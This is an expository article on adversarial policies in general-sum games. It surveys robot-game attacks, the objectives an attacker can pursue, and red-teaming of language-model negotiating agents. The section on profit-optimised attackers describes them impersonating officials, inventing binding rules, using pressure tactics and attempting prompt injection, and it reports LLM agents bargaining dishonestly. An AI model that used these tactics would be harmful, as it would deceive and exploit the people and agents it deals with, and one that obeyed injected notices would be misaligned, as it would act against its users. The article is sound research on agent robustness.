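# Adversarial policies in two-player general-sum games

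## What adversarial policies are and what changes when rewards are not opposite

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that an attacker learns against one particular trained opponent, called the victim, to make it do badly. The attacker controls the other player in a two-player game and searches by trial and error for behaviour that the victim handles poorly. It can make only the moves that the rules allow any player, and it cannot alter the victim's software or sensor readings.

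The victims come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program plays many times and training gradually shifts it towards whatever earned a higher numerical reward. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned through self-play, in which a program plays against copies or older versions of itself. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) found that self-play can still leave weaknesses, even though a copy that finds one will win games with it until training removes it. Some of the paper's attackers beat well-trained simulated robots by falling over and lying on the ground.

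They treated their games as zero-sum, meaning that one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. An attacker that increases its own reward in such a game also lowers the victim's, so it doesn't have to choose between the two goals. Many situations are not zero-sum. A buyer and a seller can both profit from a deal, and two cars can both be wrecked at a junction. A general-sum game allows for these outcomes because it places no restriction on how the two rewards relate. Doing well and hurting the victim are then different goals, and a policy that serves one may work against the other.

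### The game and its rewards

The formal setting is the two-player Markov game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gives a standard definition. At every step the game is in some state $s$, which for two wrestling robots would include the positions and speeds of their joints. The attacker and victim simultaneously choose actions $x$ and $y$, and a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, x, y)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The attacker then receives a reward $R_A$ and the victim a reward $R_V$, each of which may depend on both actions. A policy, $\pi_A$ or $\pi_V$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and in practice it is usually a neural network.

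What counts is the total over the whole game, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting that Gleave and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third. The value function is the total that a player can expect from a given state onwards:

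$$U_A(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_A(s_t, x_t, y_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The attacker draws each $x_t$ from $\pi_A$ and the victim draws each $y_t$ from $\pi_V$. The victim's value $U_V$ has the same form with $R_V$ in place of $R_A$. Both players' actions appear in both sums, so a policy's value depends on the opponent's policy, and a runner that does very well against one blocker can do very badly against another.

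A best response is a policy that earns a player the most reward against a given policy of the other player. There may be several. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

Games differ in how the two reward functions relate. A game is zero-sum if $R_V = -R_A$ in every situation, and fully cooperative if $R_V = R_A$. General-sum games include both extremes and everything in between.

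### Why a fixed victim makes the problem ordinary

Learning in a Markov game is hard when both players learn at once, because each player's progress changes the problem the other faces. An attacker avoids this difficulty by training against a victim whose policy is fixed. Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed victim by pointing out that developers commonly deploy trained models with frozen weights, and that in safety-critical systems it is standard practice to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

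If $\pi_V$ never changes, the attacker can fold it into the rules of the game. An action $x$ in state $s$ now leads to $s'$ with probability

$$T_A(s' \mid s, x) = \sum_y \pi_V(y \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, x, y)$$

Suppose that in some state the victim dodges left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, and that a lunge to the left topples it only if it dodges left. Then "lunge left" topples the victim with probability 0.7, and the attacker can treat that number as a fact about its surroundings, on a par with gravity or a slippery floor. The victim's action has dropped out of the left-hand side of the formula. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner. (If the victim has a memory, the same step works once that memory counts as part of the state.)

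The attacker does not know $T_A$, because it cannot see the victim's weights or internal activity. It therefore cannot calculate its best policy and has to learn one from play. Gleave and colleagues gave it unlimited games against the victim and trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) state the reduction as a proposition in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*. They infer from it that both players' values depend only on what the attacker does when the victim's policy is fixed.

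The reduction does not require zero-sum rewards. It determines how the environment responds to the attacker, but not which reward the attacker should train on. $R_A$ is the obvious candidate, but $-R_V$ or $R_A - R_V$ would also define a single-agent problem. These alternatives require the attacker to know the victim's reward. Guo and colleagues think this is reasonable, since rewards in a game usually depend on things that are visible in play, such as who won or how many units a player has destroyed.

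### The first attack

Gleave and colleagues took their victim policies from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, in which Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) built a set of contests between robots in a physics simulator and released the trained policies. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo, two robots with either humanoid or four-legged "ant" bodies try to topple each other or push each other out of a ring.

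The victims had trained in self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as any victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, while the ordinary blocker that Bansal and colleagues had trained won 47% against the same runner. The attacker never stood up. It dropped into a contorted heap, and the runner lost its balance and fell without any contact. The attacker never got to its feet in Kick and Defend either, but it outperformed ordinary goalkeepers.

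The attacker had found particular postures that upset the runner's policy. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to confuse the runner. Gleave and colleagues checked this with one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, although they won between 30% and 50% in Kick and Defend, where a kicker can fail unaided.

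The masking test showed how those postures defeated the runner. The runner's input includes the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues replaced these with constant values typical of the opponent's starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The masked runner won 99% of games against the fallen attacker. Masking hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Seeing the opponent helped the runner in normal play but hurt it badly against the attacker, so no single ranking of these policies by strength can be right. The test also rules out the explanation that the attacker had simply become a good blocker, because a good blocker would have stopped the masked runner too.

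The results in Sumo were weaker. A player that falls loses at once, so the attacker could not win by lying down. It learned instead to kneel stably in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did. The attack also performed poorly with ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that it matters how much the attacker can influence the victim's input. The attacker's joint positions supply 24 numbers to a humanoid victim's input and 15 to an ant's. Czempin and Gleave later found some support for this in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). The attack failed in a simple two-dimensional pushing game but succeeded once they added a channel through which each player could send the other any of 50 signals.

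### Why the first experiments kept to zero-sum games

Behzadan and Munir (2018) had already run an experiment of similar design in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained a car in a racing simulator to crash into self-driving cars. The car took 22 seconds on average to hit one victim and 51 seconds to hit another, and they interpreted the difference as a measure of how well each victim avoids collisions.

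Gleave and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance but took a different approach, explaining that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games such as driving. Even a car that drives optimally depends on other drivers not to swerve into it. If one does, the crash need not mean that the victim made a mistake.

This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games because of a classical result: under technical conditions that finite games meet, each player can secure a certain amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium secures that amount. So when the runner's results collapsed against a new opponent, Gleave and colleagues could conclude that the runner and its self-play partner had not been in equilibrium and that better play was available. In a general-sum game, each player can also secure some amount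 against any opponent, but that amount may be far below what the player gets with a partner that has its own reasons to cooperate. A fall from the higher amount to the lower one is therefore much weaker evidence that the players were not in equilibrium or that better play was available.

Czempin and Gleave studied only zero-sum games for a related reason, citing their "clear competitive setup and obvious adversarial goals". They predicted that victims from a positive-sum game, where cooperation raises the joint reward, should be easier to exploit because they may have learned to cooperate in ways an attacker can use against them. They did not test this prediction.

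A possible compromise is to keep the driving setting and restrict the attacker. *ARC* (Kuutti et al., 2021) trained an adversarial vehicle to make the car behind run into it, but limited the attacker's actions and states so that the victim could have prevented every collision.

### Where shared reward comes from

Few games outside textbooks are exactly zero-sum, and the robot contests used in the first attack were not. Bansal and colleagues scored a Sumo win as +1,000 for the winner and −1,000 for the loser, but a draw gave both players −1,000. Because of this draw penalty, an attacker that maximizes its own score has a different goal from one that minimizes the victim's. A draw is as bad as a loss for the first attacker and as good as a win for the second.

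Designers penalize draws to get the robots to fight. In *CompetEvo* (2024), where simulated robots evolve their bodies as well as their tactics, both sides of a Sumo match lose 1,000 points for a draw "to encourage confrontation", since agents might otherwise never learn to be aggressive.

You Shall Not Pass is a more telling case. In the scoring of Bansal and colleagues, a blocker that stops the runner earns 1,000 if it is standing at the end and 0 if it has fallen, while the runner loses 1,000 either way. Gleave and colleagues dropped this distinction and counted any stop as a win. Calculating from the published win rates, the runner would average about +60 against the ordinary blocker and −720 against the fallen attacker under the original end-of-game scores. The attacker would average −140, while an ordinary blocker that stayed on its feet in all its wins would average −60. The attack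 could well lower the attacker's own score, and an attacker maximizing only that score might have had no reason to lie down.

Intermediate rewards, which players collect during play on top of the reward for the result, are another source of shared reward. A humanoid robot that starts from random movements will almost never win a wrestling match by chance, so a reward for winning alone gives it nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore also rewarded the robots for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and faded these rewards out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The RoboSumo game in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) has a reward for moving towards the opponent, which two robots can earn simultaneously by walking at each other. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build economies and armies.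 In Guo and colleagues' set-up, players receive extra reward for killing enemies and collecting resources, and the resources one side gathers in its own corner of the map don't reduce the other side's score.

These departures from zero-sum are there to make training easier. All five games in Guo and colleagues' experiments depart in this way. Each has a winner and a loser, but the players' scores are not exactly opposite. Czempin and Gleave, by contrast, had to change the scoring of both their games to make them zero-sum. In a game of laser tag, for instance, they took a point from the player who was hit as well as giving one to the player who fired.

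In other games, the players do share an interest. Two negotiators who fail to agree both get nothing. Two cars that collide are both damaged, and a reward function that left out either car's damage would misdescribe the situation. Behzadan and Munir had to decide whether to count the attacker's damage when they wrote reward functions for their adversarial car. The one in their experiment gave 200 for a collision, minus the distance to the victim, and subtracted nothing for damage to the attacker. Another, for an attacker that tries to make the victim hit a third object, subtracts a penalty whenever the attacker itself collides. They also proposed damage to the attacker's car as a measure of safety, reasoning that an attack poses less risk when it does more damage to the attacker.

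### Four aims in one small game

A constructed example shows how far the attacker's goals can diverge. The attacker has four actions, the victim has two, and they play once. Each cell gives the attacker's reward first and the victim's second.

| Attacker's action | Victim plays L | Victim plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 5, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Squeeze | 4, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Spoil | 1, −2 | 6, 1 |
| Wreck | −2, −3 | −2, −3 |

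The victim always plays L, which is its best response to Share because L earns it 4 and R would earn it 2. Share is also the attacker's best response to L, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium. A victim that trained with a self-interested partner could easily settle on this equilibrium.

Researchers have considered four aims for an attacker in this position:

- The own-gain aim is to maximise the attacker's own reward.
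- The harm-only aim is to minimise the victim's reward and ignore the attacker's own.
- The gap aim is to maximise the attacker's reward minus the victim's, as in the algorithm of Guo and colleagues.
- The rational-harm aim is to minimise the victim's reward using only policies that are a best response to some policy the victim might play. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, proposed this limit to prevent self-sabotage, meaning harm-seeking behaviour that goes against the player's own interest in the game.

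Against a victim that plays L, each aim selects a different action.

| Action | Attacker's reward | Victim's reward | Gap | Joint total | Aim that selects it | Victim's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 | Own-gain | 0 |
| Squeeze | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Gap | 2 |
| Spoil | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 | Rational-harm | 3 |
| Wreck | −2 | −3 | 1 | −5 | Harm-only | 0 |

The columns show three of these choices directly. Rational-harm's choice takes a short calculation because it depends on how the attacker would fare against victims other than the actual one. Let $p$ be the probability that a hypothetical victim plays L. On average, Share then earns the attacker $5p$, Squeeze earns $3 + p$, Spoil earns $6 - 5p$ and Wreck earns −2 regardless of $p$. Spoil is best for the attacker when $p$ is at most 1/2, Squeeze when $p$ is between 1/2 and 3/4, and Share when $p$ is at least 3/4. Wreck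 is never best, so the rule excludes it. Of the other three actions, Spoil leaves the actual victim with the least, so Rational-harm selects it. Spoil counts as rational because a self-interested player would choose it against a victim that plays R.

The last column gives the victim's regret, which is the most it could have earned against the attacker's action minus what it did earn. Against Squeeze, the victim gets 0 from L and could have had 2 from R. Against Spoil, it gets −2 and could have had 1. Wreck hurts the victim most, but the victim's regret is 0 because R would also have given it −3. As in the driving example, no policy protects the victim from an attacker willing to wreck both sides, and the victim learns nothing about how to play from losing to such an attacker.

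The column for the joint total explains much of the pattern. Write $G$ for the gap, $U_A - U_V$, and $W$ for the joint total, $U_A + U_V$. Then

$$U_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(G + W), \qquad -U_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(G - W)$$

The left-hand equation is the own-gain aim and the right-hand one is the harm-only aim. Both contain the gap, but the joint total has opposite signs. For a given gap, an own-gain attacker prefers a higher total, a harm-only attacker prefers a lower one, and an attacker with the gap aim is indifferent. Share has the highest total in the game and Wreck the lowest, but both have a gap of 1, so they are equally good under the gap aim.

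In a fully cooperative game, the gap between the two players' rewards is always zero and only their total varies. An own-gain attacker therefore helps the victim as much as it can instead of attacking it. An attacker that tries to maximize the gap has nothing to learn from, since every policy scores the same. A harm-only attacker lowers its own reward as much as it lowers the victim's.

### The same game with opposite rewards

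If the attacker's rewards stay as they are and the victim's become their negatives, all four aims select Share against L. The victim now receives −5 from Share, −4 from Squeeze, −1 from Spoil and +2 from Wreck. Own-gain still selects Share, which earns the attacker 5. Harm-only also selects Share because −5 is now the victim's worst result, while Wreck, previously the most harmful action, gives the victim its best. The gap aim selects Share because the gaps are 10, 8, 2 and −4. Rational-harm selects Share because it is a best response to L and no other action hurts the victim more.

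The agreement holds in every zero-sum game with a fixed victim. If $R_V = -R_A$ at every step, then $U_V = -U_A$ for every pair of policies, so minimising $U_V$ is the same as maximising $U_A$. The gap is $2U_A$, so the same policies maximise it too. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the restriction to rational policies changes nothing here, because the policy that hurts the victim most is a best response to the victim's actual policy and therefore meets the condition. In the equations above, $W$ is always zero, which leaves only the gap to maximise. Gleave and colleagues wrote their attacker's objective as its own reward, which in a zero-sum game is equivalent to minimising the victim's.

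Guo and colleagues tested part of this in StarCraft II. They removed the intermediate rewards, leaving only 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which makes the game zero-sum. They then trained attackers with the gap aim and with the own-gain aim against the victim. Both kinds won about 98% of games, although the own-gain attackers had done far worse with the original rewards. Without the intermediate rewards, their own attack took about 1.6 million iterations to converge instead of 0.8 million. They did not repeat the test on the robot games because, they argued, robots cannot learn to stand or run without intermediate rewards. That is a sound reason to keep such rewards when training a victim, but an attacker may not need them, since the fallen blocker of Gleave and colleagues learned from the final result alone and never had to stand.

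## The view that the attacker seeks its own gain

The simplest attacker maximises the reward that the game already gives it. Against a fixed victim, its adversarial policy is a best response, or the closest approximation that training finds. The attacker differs from any other self-interested player only in having trained against one particular opponent. It harms the victim only when its highest-reward option is bad for the victim, because harm isn't part of its objective.

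The main argument for this view is that people who attack a deployed system usually want something from it, such as money, goods or a won game. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, argue that a real adversary tries different tactics, adapts, and keeps the ones that benefit it, including hard bargaining that isn't malicious. A developer who wants to know what a system will face after release should therefore test it against an opponent that also adapts to increase its own gain.

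The aim is also easy to apply because the attacker needs to know only its own score. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker can know the victim's reward, which is harder to defend in a negotiation than in a game with visible scores. A buyer knows what it paid and what the goods are worth to it, but usually not what they cost the seller.

One objection to this view is that some attackers want to cause harm, and that some weaknesses let an attacker greatly reduce the victim's payoff without raising its own. Maximizing only the attacker's payoff gives no incentive to find those weaknesses.

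### When harm stops paying

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whatever the victim loses, but in a general-sum game, further harm may stop benefiting the attacker well before the victim has lost everything. The own-gain attacker in the four-action game above chose Share, which gave the victim 4, its best result anywhere in the table. Squeeze would have left the victim with 0, but it would have given the attacker 4 instead of 5. If Share gave the attacker only 3.9, the attacker would switch to Squeeze. A small change in the attacker's rewards can therefore cause a large change in harm, so a victim that does well against an own-gain attacker in a test is safe only from attackers with similar rewards.

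Experimental data on recent language models, the systems behind chatbots, contain a case in which the attacker's best option helps the victim. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a one-shot game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. In one version the prizes were as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
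|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top 50% of the time and Column plays Left 12.5% of the time, giving Row an expected payoff of $18.75 and Column $15. When they reasoned before answering but had no random-number tool, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time as Row because of the $80 prize. As Column, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23% of the time, nearly twice the equilibrium rate.

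We can use these frequencies to calculate how a self-interested opponent would play against Luna. If Luna is Row, the opponent plays Right and expects at least $19.50, while Luna gets at most $10.50 as a by-product of the opponent seeking its own gain. If Luna is Column, the opponent always plays Top and expects about $26.20, but Luna gets about $17.70, which is more than its equilibrium $15. Both sides do better because Luna made a mistake. The opponent could have cut Luna to about $12.30 by playing Bottom, but it would have earned roughly $8.50 less.

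Foster also gave the models a random-number tool and measured how much an opponent could still gain from their habits. He used half of each model's answers to choose the opponent's best reply and the other half to test it. Against four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. One of the four was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which mostly didn't use the tool when Row's top prize was $80. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the tool in most games, the gains were indistinguishable from zero. These averages measure how predictable a model is, not how much it loses. They combine both roles, so they can include cases in which the victim also profits.

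All of this assumes a fixed victim. If the victim can learn, a self-interested attacker may also try extortion, accepting a loss now to teach the victim to give way later.

### Predicting the victim's next move

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, start with an attacker that maximises its own long-term reward against a fixed victim in games that are not zero-sum. They worry that an attacker trained only on its own games will learn little about how the victim behaves in situations those games never reached. They therefore train a second network, the imitator, to copy the victim while the attacker trains. At each step the imitator predicts the victim's action $\tilde{y}$, and the attacker takes the prediction as an extra input, so its policy becomes $\pi_A(x \mid s, \tilde{y})$.

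The imitator learns by a standard method called generative adversarial imitation learning. A further network, the discriminator $D$, looks at a state and an action and estimates how likely it is that the victim, and not the imitator, chose that action. Leaving out a term that controls how random the imitator is, the objective is

$$\max_{\tilde{\pi}_V} \min_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}_V}\left[\sum_t \log D(s_t, y_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}\left[\sum_t \log\big(1 - D(s_t, y_t)\big)\right]$$

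where $\tilde{\pi}_V$ is the imitator's policy. The discriminator makes the expression small by giving low values to the imitator's actions and high values to the victim's. The imitator makes it large by choosing actions that the discriminator takes for the victim's. If the copy is perfect, the discriminator can only guess.

Because there are few games to copy early in training, Bui and colleagues built a second version of the imitator whose objective subtracts the attacker's expected reward. In effect, this imitator earns $\log D(s_t, y_t) - R_A$ at each step, so it gains by resembling the victim and by lowering the attacker's reward. They describe the result as a stronger version of the victim. That description fits a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game the extra term makes the imitator partly a harm-only player. It could predict moves that hurt both sides and that a victim pursuing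 its own reward would never make, although the copying term limits how far its predictions can depart from the victim's behavior.

Training the two networks together creates a difficulty. The victim's policy is fixed, but the situations it meets depend on the attacker, so the behaviour that the imitator has to copy keeps shifting. Bui and colleagues ask how far the victim's expected reward, written $\Gamma$, can move when the attacker changes its policy from $\pi_A$ to $\pi_A'$. Their answer is

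$$\left|\Gamma(\pi_A') - \Gamma(\pi_A)\right| \le \frac{\gamma \mathcal{H} \sqrt{2 \ln 2}}{1-\gamma} \, \max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_A'(\cdot \mid s)\big)}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the largest absolute value of the victim's value function over all states under the old attacker. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies give the same action probabilities in a state and grows as those probabilities become more different.

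The proof compares what the victim receives at each step with what its old value function predicted. The prediction error averages zero under the old attacker, and the total change in the victim's reward under the new attacker equals the discounted sum of these errors. Each error is at most $\gamma \mathcal{H}$ times the difference between the two attackers' action probabilities, which a standard inequality bounds in terms of the square root of the divergence. Summing over the discounted steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

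With $\gamma = 0.99$, the number multiplying $\mathcal{H}$ and the square root is about 117. A divergence of only 0.01 would therefore allow the victim's reward to change by almost 12 times $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound rules out very little. It is useful for showing that the victim's reward settles once the attacker's policy does. Bui and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that the imitator's objective settles. The bound holds equally for changes that help the victim, so it doesn't imply that a better attacker does more harm.

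The attacker's training loss differs from the goal in the framework. In training, the attacker maximises $U_A - U_V$, so it receives $R_A - R_V$ at each step. Bui and colleagues took this aim of maximising the gap from Guo and colleagues, and kept it in the version they published at the AAMAS conference in 2023. Their experiments therefore test whether an imitator improves an attacker that maximises this gap, and are not evidence that an attacker should pursue its own gain.

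They trained their attackers for 35 million steps against the victim policies of Bansal and colleagues, then played 1,000 games with each. The table gives the share of games the attacker won, followed by the share it won or drew.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | With imitator | With strengthened imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% / 29% | 48% / 49% | 80% / 80% | 85% / 86% | 89% / 90% |
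| You Shall Not Pass | 38% / 38% | 56% / 56% | 68% / 68% | 58% / 58% | 67% / 67% |
| Sumo, humanoids | 7% / 7% | 22% / 61% | 36% / 77% | 73% / 88% | 72% / 87% |
| Sumo, ants | 39% / 56% | 10% / 41% | 2% / 81% | 2% / 81% | 3% / 80% |

The imitator succeeded most clearly in humanoid Sumo, where it doubled the win rate of Guo and colleagues' attack. The attacker learned to brace on both knees and dodge. In You Shall Not Pass, the plain imitator made the attack 10 points worse, and the strengthened one only recovered that loss. These comparisons depend on how well Bui and colleagues reproduced the older attacks. Their rerun of Gleave and colleagues' attack won 56% of games in You Shall Not Pass, whereas the original won 86%.

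In ant Sumo, the attackers that trained on the gap almost stopped winning and drew instead. Bui and colleagues explain that the victim can easily reach a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. Whether a draw counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. Under the original end-of-game scores, which give both players −1,000 for a draw, the strengthened-imitator attacker would average −940 and an ordinary opponent −220, so an attacker that wanted to maximise its own score would do better to play normally. In humanoid Sumo, the imitator does much better by the same calculation, averaging +440, while the attack of Guo and colleagues averages −280.

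Bui and colleagues also tested the attackers with the victim hidden from their view. In humanoid Sumo, the win rate of Guo and colleagues' attacker fell from 36% to 1%, while that of the attacker with the plain imitator fell only from 73% to 69%. However, the second attacker still had indirect information about the victim, because the imitator received the victim's state and passed on its predictions. The result shows that these predictions carry useful information, but also that the method needs access to the victim's state during play.

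### Profit as the only signal

Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of an attacker that seeks its own gain. The victims are language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to say and do on someone's behalf. The attacker is also a language model, GPT-5.2 in every experiment, and its policy is a written prompt. Neither model's weights change.

The attacker's first prompt describes the game and instructs the model to maximise its own payoff. A search procedure then writes three variants of each prompt in its pool, tests every variant against the victim, and keeps the four with the highest average profit. It repeats this for five rounds. Wang and colleagues adapted the procedure from a method for finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The original method uses a second model to judge each attempt, while theirs uses only the attacker's profit. Nobody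 labels a message as deceptive, and the victim's own result doesn't affect the selection. After the search, the attacker plays 20 new games against the same victim with the first prompt and another 20 with the best one.

The players have up to ten turns in each of four games, and can send any message they like along with their formal moves:

- In ultimatum bargaining, they divide 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, which it pays only if they agree.
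- In the first-price auction, each submits one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to either of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid.
- In bilateral trade, a good costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer. In the examples that Wang and colleagues give, the attacker is the buyer.
- In the public project game, each player gains 70 if their contributions reach 100 in total. Otherwise both get their money back.

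The search raised the attacker's average surplus, meaning its profit after costs, against every victim in every game.

| Victim | Ultimatum bargaining | First-price auction | Bilateral trade | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
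| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

In ultimatum bargaining, the players divide 100 units and each has a cost of 30, so an accepted deal leaves a surplus of 40 to share. Before the search, the attacker got about half of that surplus. A refusal gives both players 0, so if the attacker averages more than 40, the victim must have accepted some deals that were worse for it than no deal. This happened with five of the six victims. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 5 units in every game, losing 25 each time and giving the attacker a surplus of 65.

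GPT-5.2 did not cross it, but the attacker's average against GPT-5.2 is misleading. Wang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that GPT-5.2's own average surplus was −13.1. If both figures describe the same games, the two players together averaged 26 per game. Since a deal is worth 40 in total and a refusal nothing, about 65% of games, or 13 out of 20, would have ended in a deal. In those deals, the attacker would have averaged about 60 and the victim would have lost about 20. The results for the other five victims support this reading, because each pair of averages adds up to exactly 40, as it should if every game ended in a deal. The published 95% interval for GPT-5.2, 25.3 to 52.9, also supports it, since 13 deals near 60 and seven refusals would produce almost exactly that interval.

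GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the time and otherwise agreed to very bad terms. It was the hardest of the six models to exploit as measured by the attacker's profit, but it lost more per game than Kimi-K2, which lost only 2.4. An attacker's pursuit of its own gain barely constrains how much it harms the victim. An attacker that persuaded GPT-5.2 to accept a surplus of 1 in every game would have earned 39, almost the same as the optimised attacker, and would have left the victim slightly better off than with no deal.

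Bilateral trade and the public project have the same structure, with 40 to share if the project receives no more than it needs. GPT-OSS-120B paid for the whole project in every game, spending 100 on something worth 70 to it. In all three games the attacker earns nothing without a deal, so it has a reason to keep the victim negotiating.

In the auction, however, the money that the winner saves comes from the auctioneer, and a losing bidder gets 0 whether the winner paid 1 or 29. The victim's harm is the missed chance to win the item at a low price. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker earned 29.15 on average, so it paid less than 1 on average for an item worth 30, and the victim could have won it for almost as little by bidding slightly more.

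Wang and colleagues grouped the optimised attackers' messages by similarity. In all four games, some attackers posed as an official or test administrator and announced made-up rules that required the victim to accept. Others opened with an extreme demand and then offered a short list of nearby alternatives, pressed the victim to reveal its limit, or claimed that a better offer was about to expire. One auction tactic was to suggest that both sides bid low, then to bid higher than suggested. But some messages were ordinary proposals for an even split or equal contributions, which optimising for profit does not remove when they work.

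Wang and colleagues stress that the attackers relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that an agent reads so that it obeys them), but injection attempts appear in every game. A victim that accepts 5 units because it believes a forged notice has a different fault from one that is bad at bargaining, and the attacker's profit doesn't show which fault caused the loss. The rules allow any message, so exploiting either fault counts as a legitimate attack here.

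The experiment is small, with 20 games per victim and one set of payoffs per game, and it excludes games in which a player made an invalid move. Most of the effects are still far too large to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show how common such failures are in agents with other instructions, or with a limit on what they may accept. Wang and colleagues turned the worst games into warnings for the victims and found that the warnings helped.

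### Newer models and weaker attackers

Most later tests on newer models use opponents that nobody has optimised against the particular victim, but even these opponents can take nearly all the surplus. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash buy a product from a seller seeking a high price. Almost every negotiation ended in a sale, and the buyers gave away virtually all of the surplus. Instructing GPT-5.4 to fight for the user's interests raised its share of the surplus by only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Microsoft used a deliberately manipulative seller instead, the buyers walked away more often, but those that stayed did about as badly as before, because there was little left to take within the range where both sides profit.

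Wang and colleagues' unoptimised attackers took only about half of the surplus, so the set-up matters. In Microsoft's test, the seller always spoke first and opened above the buyer's limit. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that opening offers heavily influence the final agreements between language models, and that telling a model what the other side values did not reliably improve its own result. The second finding gives some support to the claim that an own-gain attacker can do without knowing the victim's reward, although these negotiators were not trained to use such information.

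In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues, another Microsoft team, relied on variety instead of optimisation. They generated about 30,000 unusual bargaining strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and gave them to a GPT-5 buyer of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4, so any lower price was worse than no sale. GPT-5 as the seller accepted such a price in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. In 1,000 games without the strategies, GPT-5 as the seller never accepted a price below $4. These rates are far below the 65% implied for GPT-5.2, but they average over every strategy. An attacker seeking profit would reuse only the few that worked.

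More capable models seem better at refusing bad deals from ordinary counterparties. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that an agent's capability determines how reliably it avoids contracts that leave it worse off than no contract. But capability doesn't make agents honest when they bargain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studied bargaining in which one side knew something the other did not, and scored agents from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 averaged between 0.9 and 1.9 for honesty when they had the information. Sellers who lacked it scored above neutral for credulity.

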